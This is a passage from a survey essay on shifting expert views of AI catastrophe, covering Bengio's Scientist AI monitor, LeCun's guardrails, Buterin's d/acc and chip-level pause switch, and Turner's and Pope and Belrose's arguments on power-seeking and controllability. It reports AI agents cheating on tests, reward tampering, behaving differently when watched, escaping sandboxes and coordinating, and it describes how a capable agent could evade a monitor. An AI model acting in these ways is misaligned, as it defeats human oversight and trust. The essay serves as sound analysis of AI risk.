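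### What Scientist AI would do

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, and that he was very confident people could build AI without hidden goals. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, quotes him as having felt "desperate" three years earlier, when he had no idea how anyone could solve the problem. His new hope came from research at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025.

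Bengio's proposal follows from his diagnosis of current systems, which he set out in September 2026 in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Developers first train a model to imitate a very large amount of human writing. People wrote that text while pursuing their own goals, so the model picks up patterns that carry those goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which they adjust the network to make highly rated behaviour more likely. After training, the model still behaves as if it were seeking rewards, so it flatters if raters preferred flattery to truth. Because of instrumental convergence, a better optimiser will also act more often to stay in operation and gain control, although nobody asked it to.

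Bengio's alternative, Scientist AI, would have no goals. His team wants to train it to explain and predict through transparent, probabilistic reasoning. It would answer truthfully without trying to please or persuade its users, and it would not act in the world. Scientists could use it to speed up research. Developers could also build more capable systems on top of it and use it to guard the agents that companies already sell. The Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, in *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив*, describes a guard that analyses agents' actions in real time and raises an alarm when it finds danger.

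Suppose an agent is about to delete a set of log files. The guard would estimate the probability that the deletion causes harm or hides something, and other software would block the action if the estimate was too high. If the guard were also an agent, it might share some of the first agent's goals and let the deletion through for that reason. A pure predictor would have no such reason, provided its training had worked.

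Bengio admits that few researchers who work on catastrophic risk share his optimism, and his own writing contains some reasons to doubt it. In 2023 he warned that people could easily turn a dialogue system into an agent that pursues goals on the internet, as a program called AutoGPT had shown. Somebody could do much the same with Scientist AI by asking it which action would best achieve a goal, taking that action and asking again. The combined system would then have goals even though the predictor itself had none. And if models acquire human goals from human text, as his account of imitation suggests, a Scientist AI that learns from the same text needs some way to represent those goals without adopting them.

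A guard also has to judge the plans of the agent it watches, and an agent much more capable than the guard may find a harmful action that looks harmless. Companies also have little commercial reason to switch, since agents are where they can make "the fast buck", as Bengio said at Davos in 2025. These doubts don't show that the method must fail, but they suggest that a working Scientist AI would be one part of a solution, and Bengio agrees that it would. He told Fortune that the wrong people could misuse even a safe method for political ends, which is why he gave LawZero a board of prominent outsiders to help decide whom to work with and what to share.

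In his formula, success would lower C, because fewer systems would have dangerous aims of their own, and might raise D by providing a new defence. It would have little effect on B, because people could still cause a catastrophe on purpose. So in the example above, with A at 60%, cutting C from 50% to 10% reduces the risk only from 9% to 6.6%.

Bengio's later statements clearly show that he remained concerned. In mid-September 2026 he was saying that humanity was "losing control" of AI. The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware* reports that he saw the destruction of humanity as the extreme case and also worried about lesser ones, such as an attack that shuts down a banking system. The same week, Canada and Germany awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars. In the October letter, he wrote that he had "never been more confident" in a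 path to AI that stays under human control. He also asked the industry to slow down, doubted that governments would regulate in time and urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. On 24 November, CBS News published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

Bengio can be both confident and alarmed because he has become more hopeful that researchers can solve the technical problem, but not that companies will wait for the solution or use it. According to the letter, LawZero is short of time and people. The January announcement was therefore a partial shift. It may have been large, but he gave no probability, so its size can't be measured.

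### LeCun's reasons for staying an optimist

LeCun left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and founded AMI Labs, but his opinion of the danger did not change. Forlini (2026) interviewed him that autumn for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* and found that he was not worried "at all" that AI would wipe out humanity.

LeCun's case begins with the limits of language models. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a report in Korean, covers an event in Seoul on 12 October where he said that AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. He argued that a system that depends on what it absorbed in training does not understand the physical world well enough, and that reaching human ability will take a new kind of AI that can grasp its surroundings and predict what happens next. If he is right, Hinton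 and Bengio misread ChatGPT in 2023. Fluent language looks like general intelligence because, until recently, only people could produce it.

He also expects the new kind of AI to be controllable. A French article, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, outlines his reasons. He argues that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine will not have it unless someone puts it there. Engineers can also build what LeCun calls objective-driven systems, for which they specify an objective and guardrails. Such a system predicts the results of its possible actions and takes one that serves the objective without crossing a guardrail. Because the guardrails are part of how the system chooses, they offer a stronger guarantee of safety than training a chatbot to decline certain requests.

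LeCun still expects AI to progress gradually and in many fields at once, so that no system will suddenly gain the power to rule over people. He said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

LeCun's points support one another. Slow progress gives engineers time to get the guardrails right, and without a will to dominate, AI systems need guardrails only to prevent accidents. Showing that one guardrail could fail does not refute LeCun, because he expects people to notice the failure and fix it.

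The 2026 incidents challenged this view somewhat, but LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about them and blamed the companies for leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test AI. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini. Bengio says that agents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. Both descriptions can be true, because the agents may have been following incentives from their training even though no person had asked for the break-in. LeCun is probably right that better containment would have stopped it, but OpenAI, one of the world's richest and most experienced developers, did not build that containment. His argument depends on engineers both knowing good safety standards and applying them.

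His exception for mathematics and software is also large, because software work includes breaking into computers and much of the research that produces better AI. A system could do great damage in those areas without understanding physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

Hinton and LeCun both think that humans acquired their desire for power through natural selection. But Hinton argues that competition between companies is a new selection process that could favour similar traits in AI. His older argument, from instrumental convergence, doesn't depend on AI having such a desire.

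Guardrails are the obvious defence against that, but LeCun's objective-driven machine is very close to the optimizer that Yudkowsky had come to see as deadly by 2002. LeCun thinks engineers can write down a goal and limits that they would be content to see followed exactly. Bengio doubts it, and points out in the *FAQ* that societies have been trying to do this with laws for centuries and corporations still find loopholes. LeCun can answer that engineers, unlike legislators dealing with corporations, can redesign the thing they are trying to control. Whether engineers could do so before a serious failure depends on how gradual progress is.

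### Employer, research and prior beliefs

The timing of their job changes is evidence against the simplest explanation for the split, that each man's job shaped his view. LeCun worked at Meta, which released many of its models openly and stood to lose from strict rules, but he kept his opinion after leaving. Hinton spoke out as he left Google, but he must have changed his mind while he still worked there, since the change was one of his reasons for going. Bengio was a university professor with no such employer to offend. LeCun and Bengio now have interests of another kind. LeCun's AMI Labs has more to gain if language models turn out to be a dead end, and Bengio's LawZero has received money from organisations that exist partly to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Each man held the relevant belief before he founded his organisation, so the belief may have led to the interest.

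Their research programmes explain more of the difference. LeCun works on systems that predict events in the physical world, and he judges language models by what they lack. Bengio was working on deliberate reasoning, which had improved in GPT-4, and he thought he might know how to supply what was still missing. He agreed with LeCun that language models lacked fundamental pieces but disagreed about how soon somebody would find them.

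The three men saw the same products, but under Bayes' rule those products were not equally strong evidence for all of them. Imagine two researchers who each give human-level AI within 20 years a probability of 10%. One thinks a system as fluent as GPT-4 was eight times as likely to appear if human-level AI is that close than if it isn't. The other thinks it was only 1.2 times as likely, because fluency is a poor sign of understanding. After seeing GPT-4, the first should raise the probability to 47% and the second to 12%. Both have reasoned correctly, and their estimates differ because they held different theories of intelligence before GPT-4 appeared.

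Their earlier beliefs about control matter at least as much. Bengio had accepted Russell's argument in 2019, so a shorter timeline was enough to alarm him. LeCun thinks that engineers will choose a machine's goals and can limit what it does. To him, a shorter timeline alone would mean that something he welcomes will arrive sooner. He would also have to change his mind about control to join the other two. This may be the best single explanation of why he kept his position, and it also fits his reaction to the events of summer 2026, when he treated the escaped agents as a failure of security engineering.

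Each side also offers a psychological explanation for the other's views. LeCun says that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI is common. He accuses effective altruists at AI companies of paranoia. This explanation fits Hinton and Bengio poorly, because Hinton says he changed his mind after comparing brains with computers, and Bengio says he did so because of a chatbot. Bengio's point about motivated reasoning could apply to LeCun, who has also spent his career on AI, but so had Hinton, and he still changed his mind.

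By 2026 Bengio and LeCun were each running a new organisation that aimed to replace the dominant way of building AI. Both say that a better design would avoid the failures of that year. LeCun thinks existing systems are too limited to threaten humanity, while Bengio fears that companies will make them powerful enough to do so before his alternative is ready.

Three people are too few to settle which of these explanations is correct. LeCun and Bengio differ in employer, research programme and prior beliefs, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one of these. The three cases also can't show how common such changes of mind are among leading researchers. Even if the three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion who changed their minds would run from about 9% to 99%. They are not a random sample, and people retell their story partly because they disagreed.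 Hinton's and Bengio's views also don't count as two independent expert opinions against LeCun's, because Bengio took part of his argument from Hinton.

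## Vitalik Buterin: defensive acceleration as a position between the camps

Hinton and Bengio joined the pessimists, while LeCun stayed with the optimists. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, agreed with much of what each side said and proposed a programme called d/acc. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He set out the programme on 27 November 2023, ten days after OpenAI's board tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. The attempt started an argument between the two camps about whether the company was moving too fast.

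### Andreessen's manifesto and effective accelerationism

The month before, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published his "techno-optimist manifesto". He called for new enthusiasm about technology and for using markets and capitalism to build it. He rejected what he saw as an ideology of stagnation, whose followers fear advances and want to keep the world as it is.

Effective accelerationists start from the same premise. Beff Jezos, the pseudonym of one of the movement's founders, summarizes their view as a belief that technological progress has brought enormous benefits and that people should speed it up to get more of them sooner. Many who think this way also distrust efforts to slow technology, because they expect anyone with the power to do so to eventually abuse it. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, counts Andreessen among the accelerationists and describes effective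 altruists as their opponents in the fight at OpenAI.

Buterin wrote his essay in response to the manifesto and, as Fortune (2023) noted, endorsed many elements of it. The people he thanked for comments included Nate Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

### The argument of 2023

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) begins with a chart of life expectancy over the past century. The world wars, the Spanish flu and the Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but they are small compared with the rise that came from better food, sanitation and medicine. Buterin concludes that delaying technology by even a decade would do great harm, and that arguments for slowing it down should make people uneasy.

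Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about how people solved the problems that technology caused. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research. In Buterin's phrase, version N of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem and version N+1 fixes it, but only when people set out to fix it. He argues that profit-seeking alone would not have been enough, so the direction of progress matters as well as its speed.

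Buterin considers superintelligent AI an exception to technology's good record. People who call AI "just another technology" compare it to the printing press and the aeroplane, and he agrees that pessimists were wrong about those. He compares it instead to humans overtaking monkeys, which belongs to a much smaller class of events, because AI is a new kind of mind that could become the dominant species. He argues that a climate disaster, a pandemic or a nuclear war would leave survivors to rebuild, while a hostile superintelligence might leave none. His reason for expecting hostility is instrumental convergence, the argument that Yudkowsky and Hinton also use. He calls all of this speculative but thinks it has survived enough scrutiny to deserve some worry.

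On the day he published the essay, Buterin wrote on X that his p(doom) was "around 0.1". In an August 2025 debate with Shapira, he gave 12%. That change multiplies the odds by 1.23, which is too small to distinguish from rounding.

Buterin fears dictatorship as well as extinction. Dictators have always depended on other people, who can be slow, inattentive or unwilling to shoot, but robot soldiers would not refuse an order. OpenAI was serving more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and Buterin suspects that similar technology would let a political elite of 500 people, or even five, control a country.

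This second fear makes him wary of many pessimists' plans. Some want a single international consortium to develop the most advanced AI, and he thinks such a body would easily turn into a world government. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would rather see one organisation get a ten-year head start in advanced AI or everybody wait ten years. Most respondents chose the delay in all nine, whether the organisation was a company, a government or an international body. The respondents were self-selected, so the polls are weak evidence about the general public, but they suggest that many people interested in technology share his distrust.

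Buterin doesn't trust competition to solve the problem either. Some optimists hope that many rival AIs would keep each other in check. Ethereum's developers wanted a similar balance among the programs that run their network, and it took deliberate work to bring the share of the leading one, Prysm, from over 70% to under 45%. An AI that could improve itself might pull so far ahead that no such effort could restore the balance.

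### Four fields of defence

Buterin's alternative to both central control and open competition is to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. He draws on geography to explain why. Switzerland's mountains made it hard to invade, which he thinks helped its people govern themselves, while the open steppes of Eurasia had the opposite effect. He argues that technology can also shift the balance between attack and defence. He acknowledges that effective altruists had already developed much of this idea under the name "differential technology development".

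Buterin divides defence into four fields. The first is large-scale physical defence, by which he mostly means infrastructure that keeps working in a crisis. The satellite internet service Starlink, for instance, kept Ukraine connected during the war. In biology, he wants a system that could detect a new pandemic and give people around the world a vaccine within a month, perhaps as a nasal spray they could take themselves.

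The other two fields concern information. He calls the work cyber defence when reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, and info-defence when they may not. One example of cyber defence is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. A website could use one to check that a visitor is a citizen of some country and has not already signed up, without learning the visitor's name. Info-defence covers problems such as misleading political claims. His example is Community Notes on X, where users write corrections to posts and an algorithm displays those that people across the political spectrum approve of.

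In Bengio's formula, such measures would raise D, the chance that existing defences prevent a catastrophe. In the earlier example, raising D from 80% to 90% cuts the risk from 9% to 4.5%. That is a larger reduction than Bengio's own project achieved there by cutting C to 10%, because better defences help against both malicious people and misaligned machines.

But a defence that stops a terrorist might do little against a superintelligence. Buterin admits that his four fields do not address superintelligence, which he calls "the big elephant in the room". For that problem, he suggests enhancing people. Developers would start with tools that keep a person involved at every step, move on to brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually copy human minds onto computers. He argues that people who only gave orders to a much cleverer machine would not stay in charge for long, and that even a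 kind superintelligence would probably keep them as pets.

### Liability and a pause button

In January 2025 Buterin published a sequel, "d/acc: one year later", which also appeared in Chinese as *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?* (2025). He reported progress on open-source vaccines and on the use of zero-knowledge proofs in government identity schemes. He also took seriously the possibility that human-level AI was three years away and superintelligence three years after that, and he thought enhancing people would almost certainly take longer. He thought that speeding up good technologies would not be enough on such a schedule and that governments would also have to slow down dangerous ones, which he discussed two ways of doing.

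His first choice was liability, which means making people pay for the harm their AI does. It could apply to users, to the companies that deploy a system and to its developers. Legislators would not have to predict which systems will be dangerous, and business customers who might have to pay damages would demand safer products. Bitcoinist, another cryptocurrency outlet, reports that he admitted open-source models and powerful militaries complicate the plan. Liability also works better for moderate harms than for extinction, the harm he fears most, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue.

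If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support a "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware. Manufacturers would build a small trusted chip into each of the most powerful AI computers, which would keep running only if the chip received digital signatures every week from three international bodies. In an emergency, the bodies could shut the computers down by withholding their signatures. The same signatures would work for every machine, so no government could switch off its rivals' computers and keep its own running. Buterin estimated that a pause could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, giving people time to prepare.

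An accelerationist would object to building such a switch at all, while supporters of a general pause would object that he doesn't want to press it yet. He made this position explicit in December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres. Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI* (2025) reports his reply that policymakers should build the pause button now, for use if the danger became more acute, and should treat giant data centres differently from small, decentralised systems.

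He held the same position in February 2026, when he wrote in a post, quoted in Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026), of "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration". By December he was arguing with people much closer to the pessimists. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* describes a proposal called Plan C, in which laboratories that care about safety would gain a lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. Buterin objected that a closed race would concentrate power and make even the careful laboratories suspicious of one another. He preferred to spread defensive capacity widely and give more people access to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

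That preference is hard to combine with the soft pause. Switching off large data centres would stop companies from training bigger models, but it could not stop people from running models they had already downloaded to their own machines.

### Did Buterin change camp?

Buterin doesn't count as a convert under the test in the first section, because he cites no dated statement of an earlier, different view. He comes closest to describing a change of mind when he says he departs from "open enthusiasm for progress-no-matter-what-its-form" with a heavy heart. The remark shows that he would like to be more of an accelerationist, but it doesn't show that he ever was one.

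Buterin's known record before 2023 is weak evidence that he was already concerned about AI. In 2021 he donated to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks. Its work covers nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI, so the donation alone doesn't show what he thought about superintelligence. In the same year, an accidental windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, paid for two organisations that he describes in the essay, CryptoRelief and Balvi. Both fund work against Covid, and Balvi also funds defences against other airborne diseases. He was therefore involved in biological defence two years before he wrote about d/acc, and had worked on cryptography for even longer. Much of d/acc looks like a new name for things he already supported, though it is unclear when he began to fear AI.

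Buterin's views on policy shifted somewhat between 2023 and 2025, from a general preference for defence to specific ways of restraining AI. The idea of restraint was not entirely new to him, because he had already asked in his 2023 essay whether people might prefer an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research to a licensing scheme. He is hard to count in either camp because he thinks catastrophe is a serious possibility, as pessimists do, but wants most technology to go faster.

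Buterin also has a stake in the programme, because it gives blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs, the technologies on which he built his career, a part in protecting civilisation. He concedes that calling some of his favourite social tools "defence" is a stretch. His stake is a reason to examine his list of defensive technologies closely, but it has less bearing on his p(doom), since an Ethereum founder could promote cryptography without predicting a 10% chance of disaster.

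### Objections to d/acc

The plan depends on telling defensive technologies from offensive ones, and many can be either. A program that finds flaws in software helps owners repair them and attackers exploit them. Buterin accepts that the classification will be imperfect, but replies that "freedom" and "the rule of law" also have unclear boundaries and are still worth promoting. This reply is convincing for clean indoor air, which nobody can use as a weapon, but much less so for computer security, where the two sides often need the same tool and whoever uses it faster has the advantage. Making powerful models freely available would help both attackers and defenders.

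Pessimists make the more serious complaint that smog and the hole in the ozone layer did their damage over years, which gave people time to notice the problem and invent a better version of the technology. If the harmful version is a superintelligence, people may not get to invent another. The strength of this objection depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. RT en Español's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios ante el avance* (2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, reports that Buterin traces two opposed views of AI's future to different assumptions about how fast and how far AI will progress.

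The soft pause is his main answer to a sudden danger, because it would give people more time to respond. One critic quoted by Coinlive called it naive to expect such a pause without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but said that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult. That is true, but it doesn't make his plan better than the others. A better defence is that very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments would have only a few factories to supervise. They would still have to agree on the switch before an emergency, when many of them would doubt that one was coming.

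A third worry is that anybody can claim the label. Buterin encourages this to some extent. He tells accelerationists that d/acc is a more selective subspecies of e/acc, and he makes a similar pitch to libertarians and public health advocates. Pessimists can point to its roots in effective altruism. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought the essay more sensible than either e/acc or doomerism. But Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, also observed that Buterin had not specified how markets would have to change. Without such changes, a company could describe whatever it already sold as defensive.

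Buterin's 2025 policies make it harder for people in either camp to claim the label "defensive acceleration." The policies would put an off switch in every large AI computer but leave it unused for now. Most accelerationists would presumably reject the switch, and people who want a halt today would reject waiting to use it.

### Praise from both camps, but few recruits

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin in 2024 for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said Buterin's essay had won praise both from people who wanted to speed up AI and from people who were afraid of it. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First borrowed the essay's idea for a programme it named "def/acc".

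In November 2024, Ethereum's Devcon conference held a one-day summit on d/acc. The recording *d/acc closing panel* (2024) lists Buterin alongside the economists Robin Hanson, a long-standing critic of Yudkowsky's arguments, and Eli Dourado, who had commented on a draft of the 2023 essay. No prominent accelerationist or pessimist appears to have given up an old allegiance for d/acc, and speaking on the panel doesn't show that Hanson or Dourado joined the movement. Accelerationists who liked d/acc had little reason to switch, since Buterin had offered it to them as a variety of what they already believed.

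## Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose: alignment researchers who rejected arguments for doom

Buterin expects a superintelligence to be hostile because gaining control would help it achieve almost any aim. Alex Turner led the work that formalized part of this argument, known as instrumental convergence, in mathematics. He later decided that people were drawing the wrong lessons from such results, and in 2024 he published an essay attacking many of the usual arguments for AI catastrophe. In October 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years.

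Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner had helped to change his mind, went further toward optimism. In 2023 he and Nora Belrose argued that AI is easy to control and put the risk of extinction at 1%.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some sceptics, including LeCun, had suggested that people fear power-hungry machines because they imagine machines as human. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) looked for a reason to expect machines to seek power that had nothing to do with human nature. They studied Markov decision processes, simplified worlds with a finite number of states in which an agent's actions affect which state comes next. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

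In a small example that contains most of the idea, an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it enters a corridor and can settle permanently in either a red room or a blue room. The agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, so only its final state matters. Rewards of 10, 5 and 1 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in two of them, so going left is best in those two and going right is best in the other four.

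The particular numbers don't matter. Whenever shutdown is the best outcome, swapping its value with the red room's gives a reward function for which going right is best. So going right is best at least as often as going left. With 99 rooms on the right and 100 different values, shutdown would be best in only one case in 100.

When Turner and his co-authors write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they are counting rearrangements in this way. They also define power, as the agent's average ability to achieve whatever goal it might have:

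POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s) is the most total reward the agent can collect from s onwards. E is the average over possible reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The corridor has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Going right is therefore the power-seeking choice, and it is also optimal for most reward functions.

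The paper applies the result to Pac-Man. If a ghost is just to the player's left, moving left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

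The authors acknowledged that their proofs cover only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. The proofs don't establish when real systems might seek power, although the authors expected the main conclusions to carry over. They also pointed out that developers don't pick reward functions at random. In the example, a developer who wants the agent to accept shutdown can give that state the 10, and then it doesn't matter that four of the six arrangements favour the corridor. The theorems therefore support worry about a goal that nobody chose carefully much more than worry about one that somebody did, though the authors thought that rewards without bad incentives might be hard to write.

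### Reward as a training signal

Turner already had doubts about this way of thinking in September 2021, when he told the podcast AXRP that maximising an objective was an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from a powerful AI. His own theorems describe agents that survey every outcome they could bring about and pick the best, and at the time he saw the theorems as a reason not to build such agents. A year later he was arguing that ordinary training doesn't produce them.

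In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against the idea that an AI trained with rewards will come to want reward, much as an addict wants a drug. Prominent writers, including Yudkowsky, had forecast disaster partly on that basis. Turner admits that he believed this himself when he wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, and he credits Pope with challenging his assumptions.

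In the essay's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were about rubbish and bins. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but nothing in its training has given it a motive to.

Turner argued that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that care mainly about reward. He compared this to evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce people who care mainly about doing so. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets rewards only for reaching a goal that happens to be the one red object in the room, training favours an interest in red objects as much as an interest in reward.

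He also argued that a robot that cares about tidying would have a reason not to press the button. Pressing it would make the robot care about pressing buttons instead, and less rubbish would reach the bin. This is instrumental convergence again, but here it counts against one of the pessimists' predictions. In a footnote, Pope added that the AI would probably still want control of the button, to prevent changes to its values that it didn't endorse. He classed that as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. Even in 2022, the two men did not think that disproving reward-seeking also ruled out power-seeking.

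If Turner is right, the power-seeking theorems are a poor guide to trained systems. They describe what would maximise a given reward function, but a trained network may have picked up other aims, or habits that don't maximise anything. A defender of the theorems can answer that the reward function in the proofs could represent whatever aims the network ended up with, rather than the reward used in training. An agent that aims for tidy rooms and plans well will find it as useful to keep its options open as an agent that aims for reward would. This seems correct to me as far as it goes, but no theorem can settle whether trained networks pursue their aims that single-mindedly, or which aims training gives them.

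### What Turner conceded later

The essay's scope was narrower than its title suggested. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern, who told Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, searches ahead for moves likely to lead to a win. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, without using a model to plan ahead.

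Part of the remaining disagreement is about words. A training algorithm can search for a network that earns high reward and find one whose goal is something other than reward. Bengio, who thinks trained models behave as if they were seeking reward, may often be talking about the algorithm's goal when Turner takes him to mean the network's goal.

Turner reviewed the essay on his website, TurnTrout, after people asked whether the behaviour of models in 2025 had refuted it. Those models often cheated, for example by writing a test's expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner calls this specification gaming, which means finding an unintended way to earn a good score. He distinguishes it from wanting the score for its own sake. His main evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude, step by step, into rewriting its own reward function.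 Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

That result fits his prediction, but it covers only tampering, and he acknowledges that nobody can reliably test why a model took a particular action. The distinction also matters less to anyone worried about harm, because an agent that breaks into a computer to pass a test does the same damage whether it was pursuing the score or had only learned that breaking in works.

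Turner did withdraw one argument, that training could not strengthen a desire for reward because a system would have no knowledge of reward early in training. But a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and may already associate clever AIs with pursuing it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still expects that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He published a test under which he would be wrong if a system chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, in varied settings, and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

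In the same review, Turner also wrote that alignment and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) seemed "way easier" than he had thought in mid-2022. He had become less worried about alignment in general, though more worried about one particular failure.

### The 2024 essay

By March 2024 Turner feared that lobbyists and researchers in Washington were asking for policies based on unsound arguments. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" means existential risk), Turner (2024) found too little evidence that future language models would threaten humanity on their own initiative, without someone prompting them towards a large-scale task. If models posed no such threat, people could rely more on experiments, finding and correcting faults as they went, and could use AI systems as tools that carry out requests.

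Turner did not dismiss existential risk in the essay. He remained concerned about people deliberately building AI agents, automating economic decisions, or using AI to centralise power, and about misuse by states. A reader who remembered only the title could easily have assumed he thought catastrophe very unlikely.

### Pope and Belrose's case that AI is easy to control

Pope and Belrose came much closer to that position. In late 2023 they launched the website AI Optimists with the essay "AI is easy to control". Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their estimate of a 1% chance that future AI will cause human extinction, "a tail risk worth considering".

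They base their case on a comparison between neural networks and people. Parents and employers can influence someone only from outside, by talking to them or by rewarding and punishing what they do. They can't look up or change the strength of a connection in the person's brain. Developers, by contrast, can read every parameter in a neural network. During training, they calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's error, then adjust all the parameters at once to reduce it. They also choose what the network learns from and can run the same experiment on many copies.

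Pope and Belrose reasoned that most people turn out reasonably decent despite society's clumsy methods of raising them, so much stronger methods should work at least as well on AI. They expected this to hold even if AI came to think too fast for people to supervise it directly, because developers could give it good values beforehand. Pope had also argued that controlling AI is easier to study than controlling humans, for practical and legal reasons, so methods for controlling AI should improve faster.

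*Quick takes on AI is easy to control* objects that having the parameters is different from understanding them. Researchers will probably work out what goes on inside these networks eventually, but progress has been slow, and they have to do it before developers need the knowledge. Pope and Belrose have a partial answer, because the training calculation finds which parameters to change even when nobody knows what they do.

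But the calculation corrects only the errors that training reveals. If human graders reward answers they like, training finds a network that produces those answers, but the graders might not like the network if they could see how it worked. A network that behaves well only when it detects a test would earn the same score as one that behaves well all the time.

Pope and Belrose expected training to remove a hidden plot of this kind, because the connections involved could be put to better use. Byrnes replied that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain doesn't necessarily erase it. Belrose said the objection confused her. The example shows that a system can keep learning without losing every aim it isn't using, so Pope and Belrose's argument depends more on their claim about network training in particular. It doesn't prove that a network would keep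 such a desire, because nobody trains a brain by calculating how each connection contributed to an error.

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher who commented under Byrnes's post, shared much of their outlook. He agreed that developers have advantages in controlling neural networks that nobody has with humans, and that evolution is a misleading comparison in many respects. But he thought a risk estimate below 1% was too low. Someone could accept every advantage on the list and still agree with him, because being easier to control than a human is a modest standard for a system that might become far more capable than any human and run as millions of copies.

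Belrose said the argument would hold for almost any system that developers align by adjusting its internals directly, even if it didn't resemble today's language models. Failures in many kinds of system could therefore count against it. The 1% estimate predates the agent break-ins of 2026, so it can't show what she or Pope thinks now. A single estimate from one date also can't show that either of them changed sides.

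### Turner's one-in-three estimate

Turner gave his estimate at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi on 23 October 2026. NDTV reported in *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* that he saw a one-in-three chance that AI would kill humanity within the next decade without being told to. He added, "It depends on what we do next."

NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) describes a broader event (human extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation) and gives no deadline. It also includes his caution that the number was an intuitive judgement, not the output of a model. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) repeated the narrower version the same day, but it seems to summarise NDTV's report, so it doesn't help decide between the two versions.

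On either version, Turner was far from Pope and Belrose's 2023 position. A probability of one in three is odds of 1:2, while 1% is odds of 1:99, so the odds differ by a factor of almost 50, or 3.9 in log-odds. How far Turner's own view moved is harder to measure without a comparable figure from 2024.

His reasons in New Delhi were mostly about control. Developers train AI systems without fully understanding what the systems will prioritise, and can't reliably set those priorities. A system may act differently when it detects that someone is watching. Turner said a researcher at a leading laboratory had told him that people there no longer checked AI-generated work themselves and had built another AI to monitor it. He also cited reports of agents that cheated in tests, hid what they had done and coordinated with one another. He feared an intelligence explosion, which would leave people less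 time to notice mistakes.

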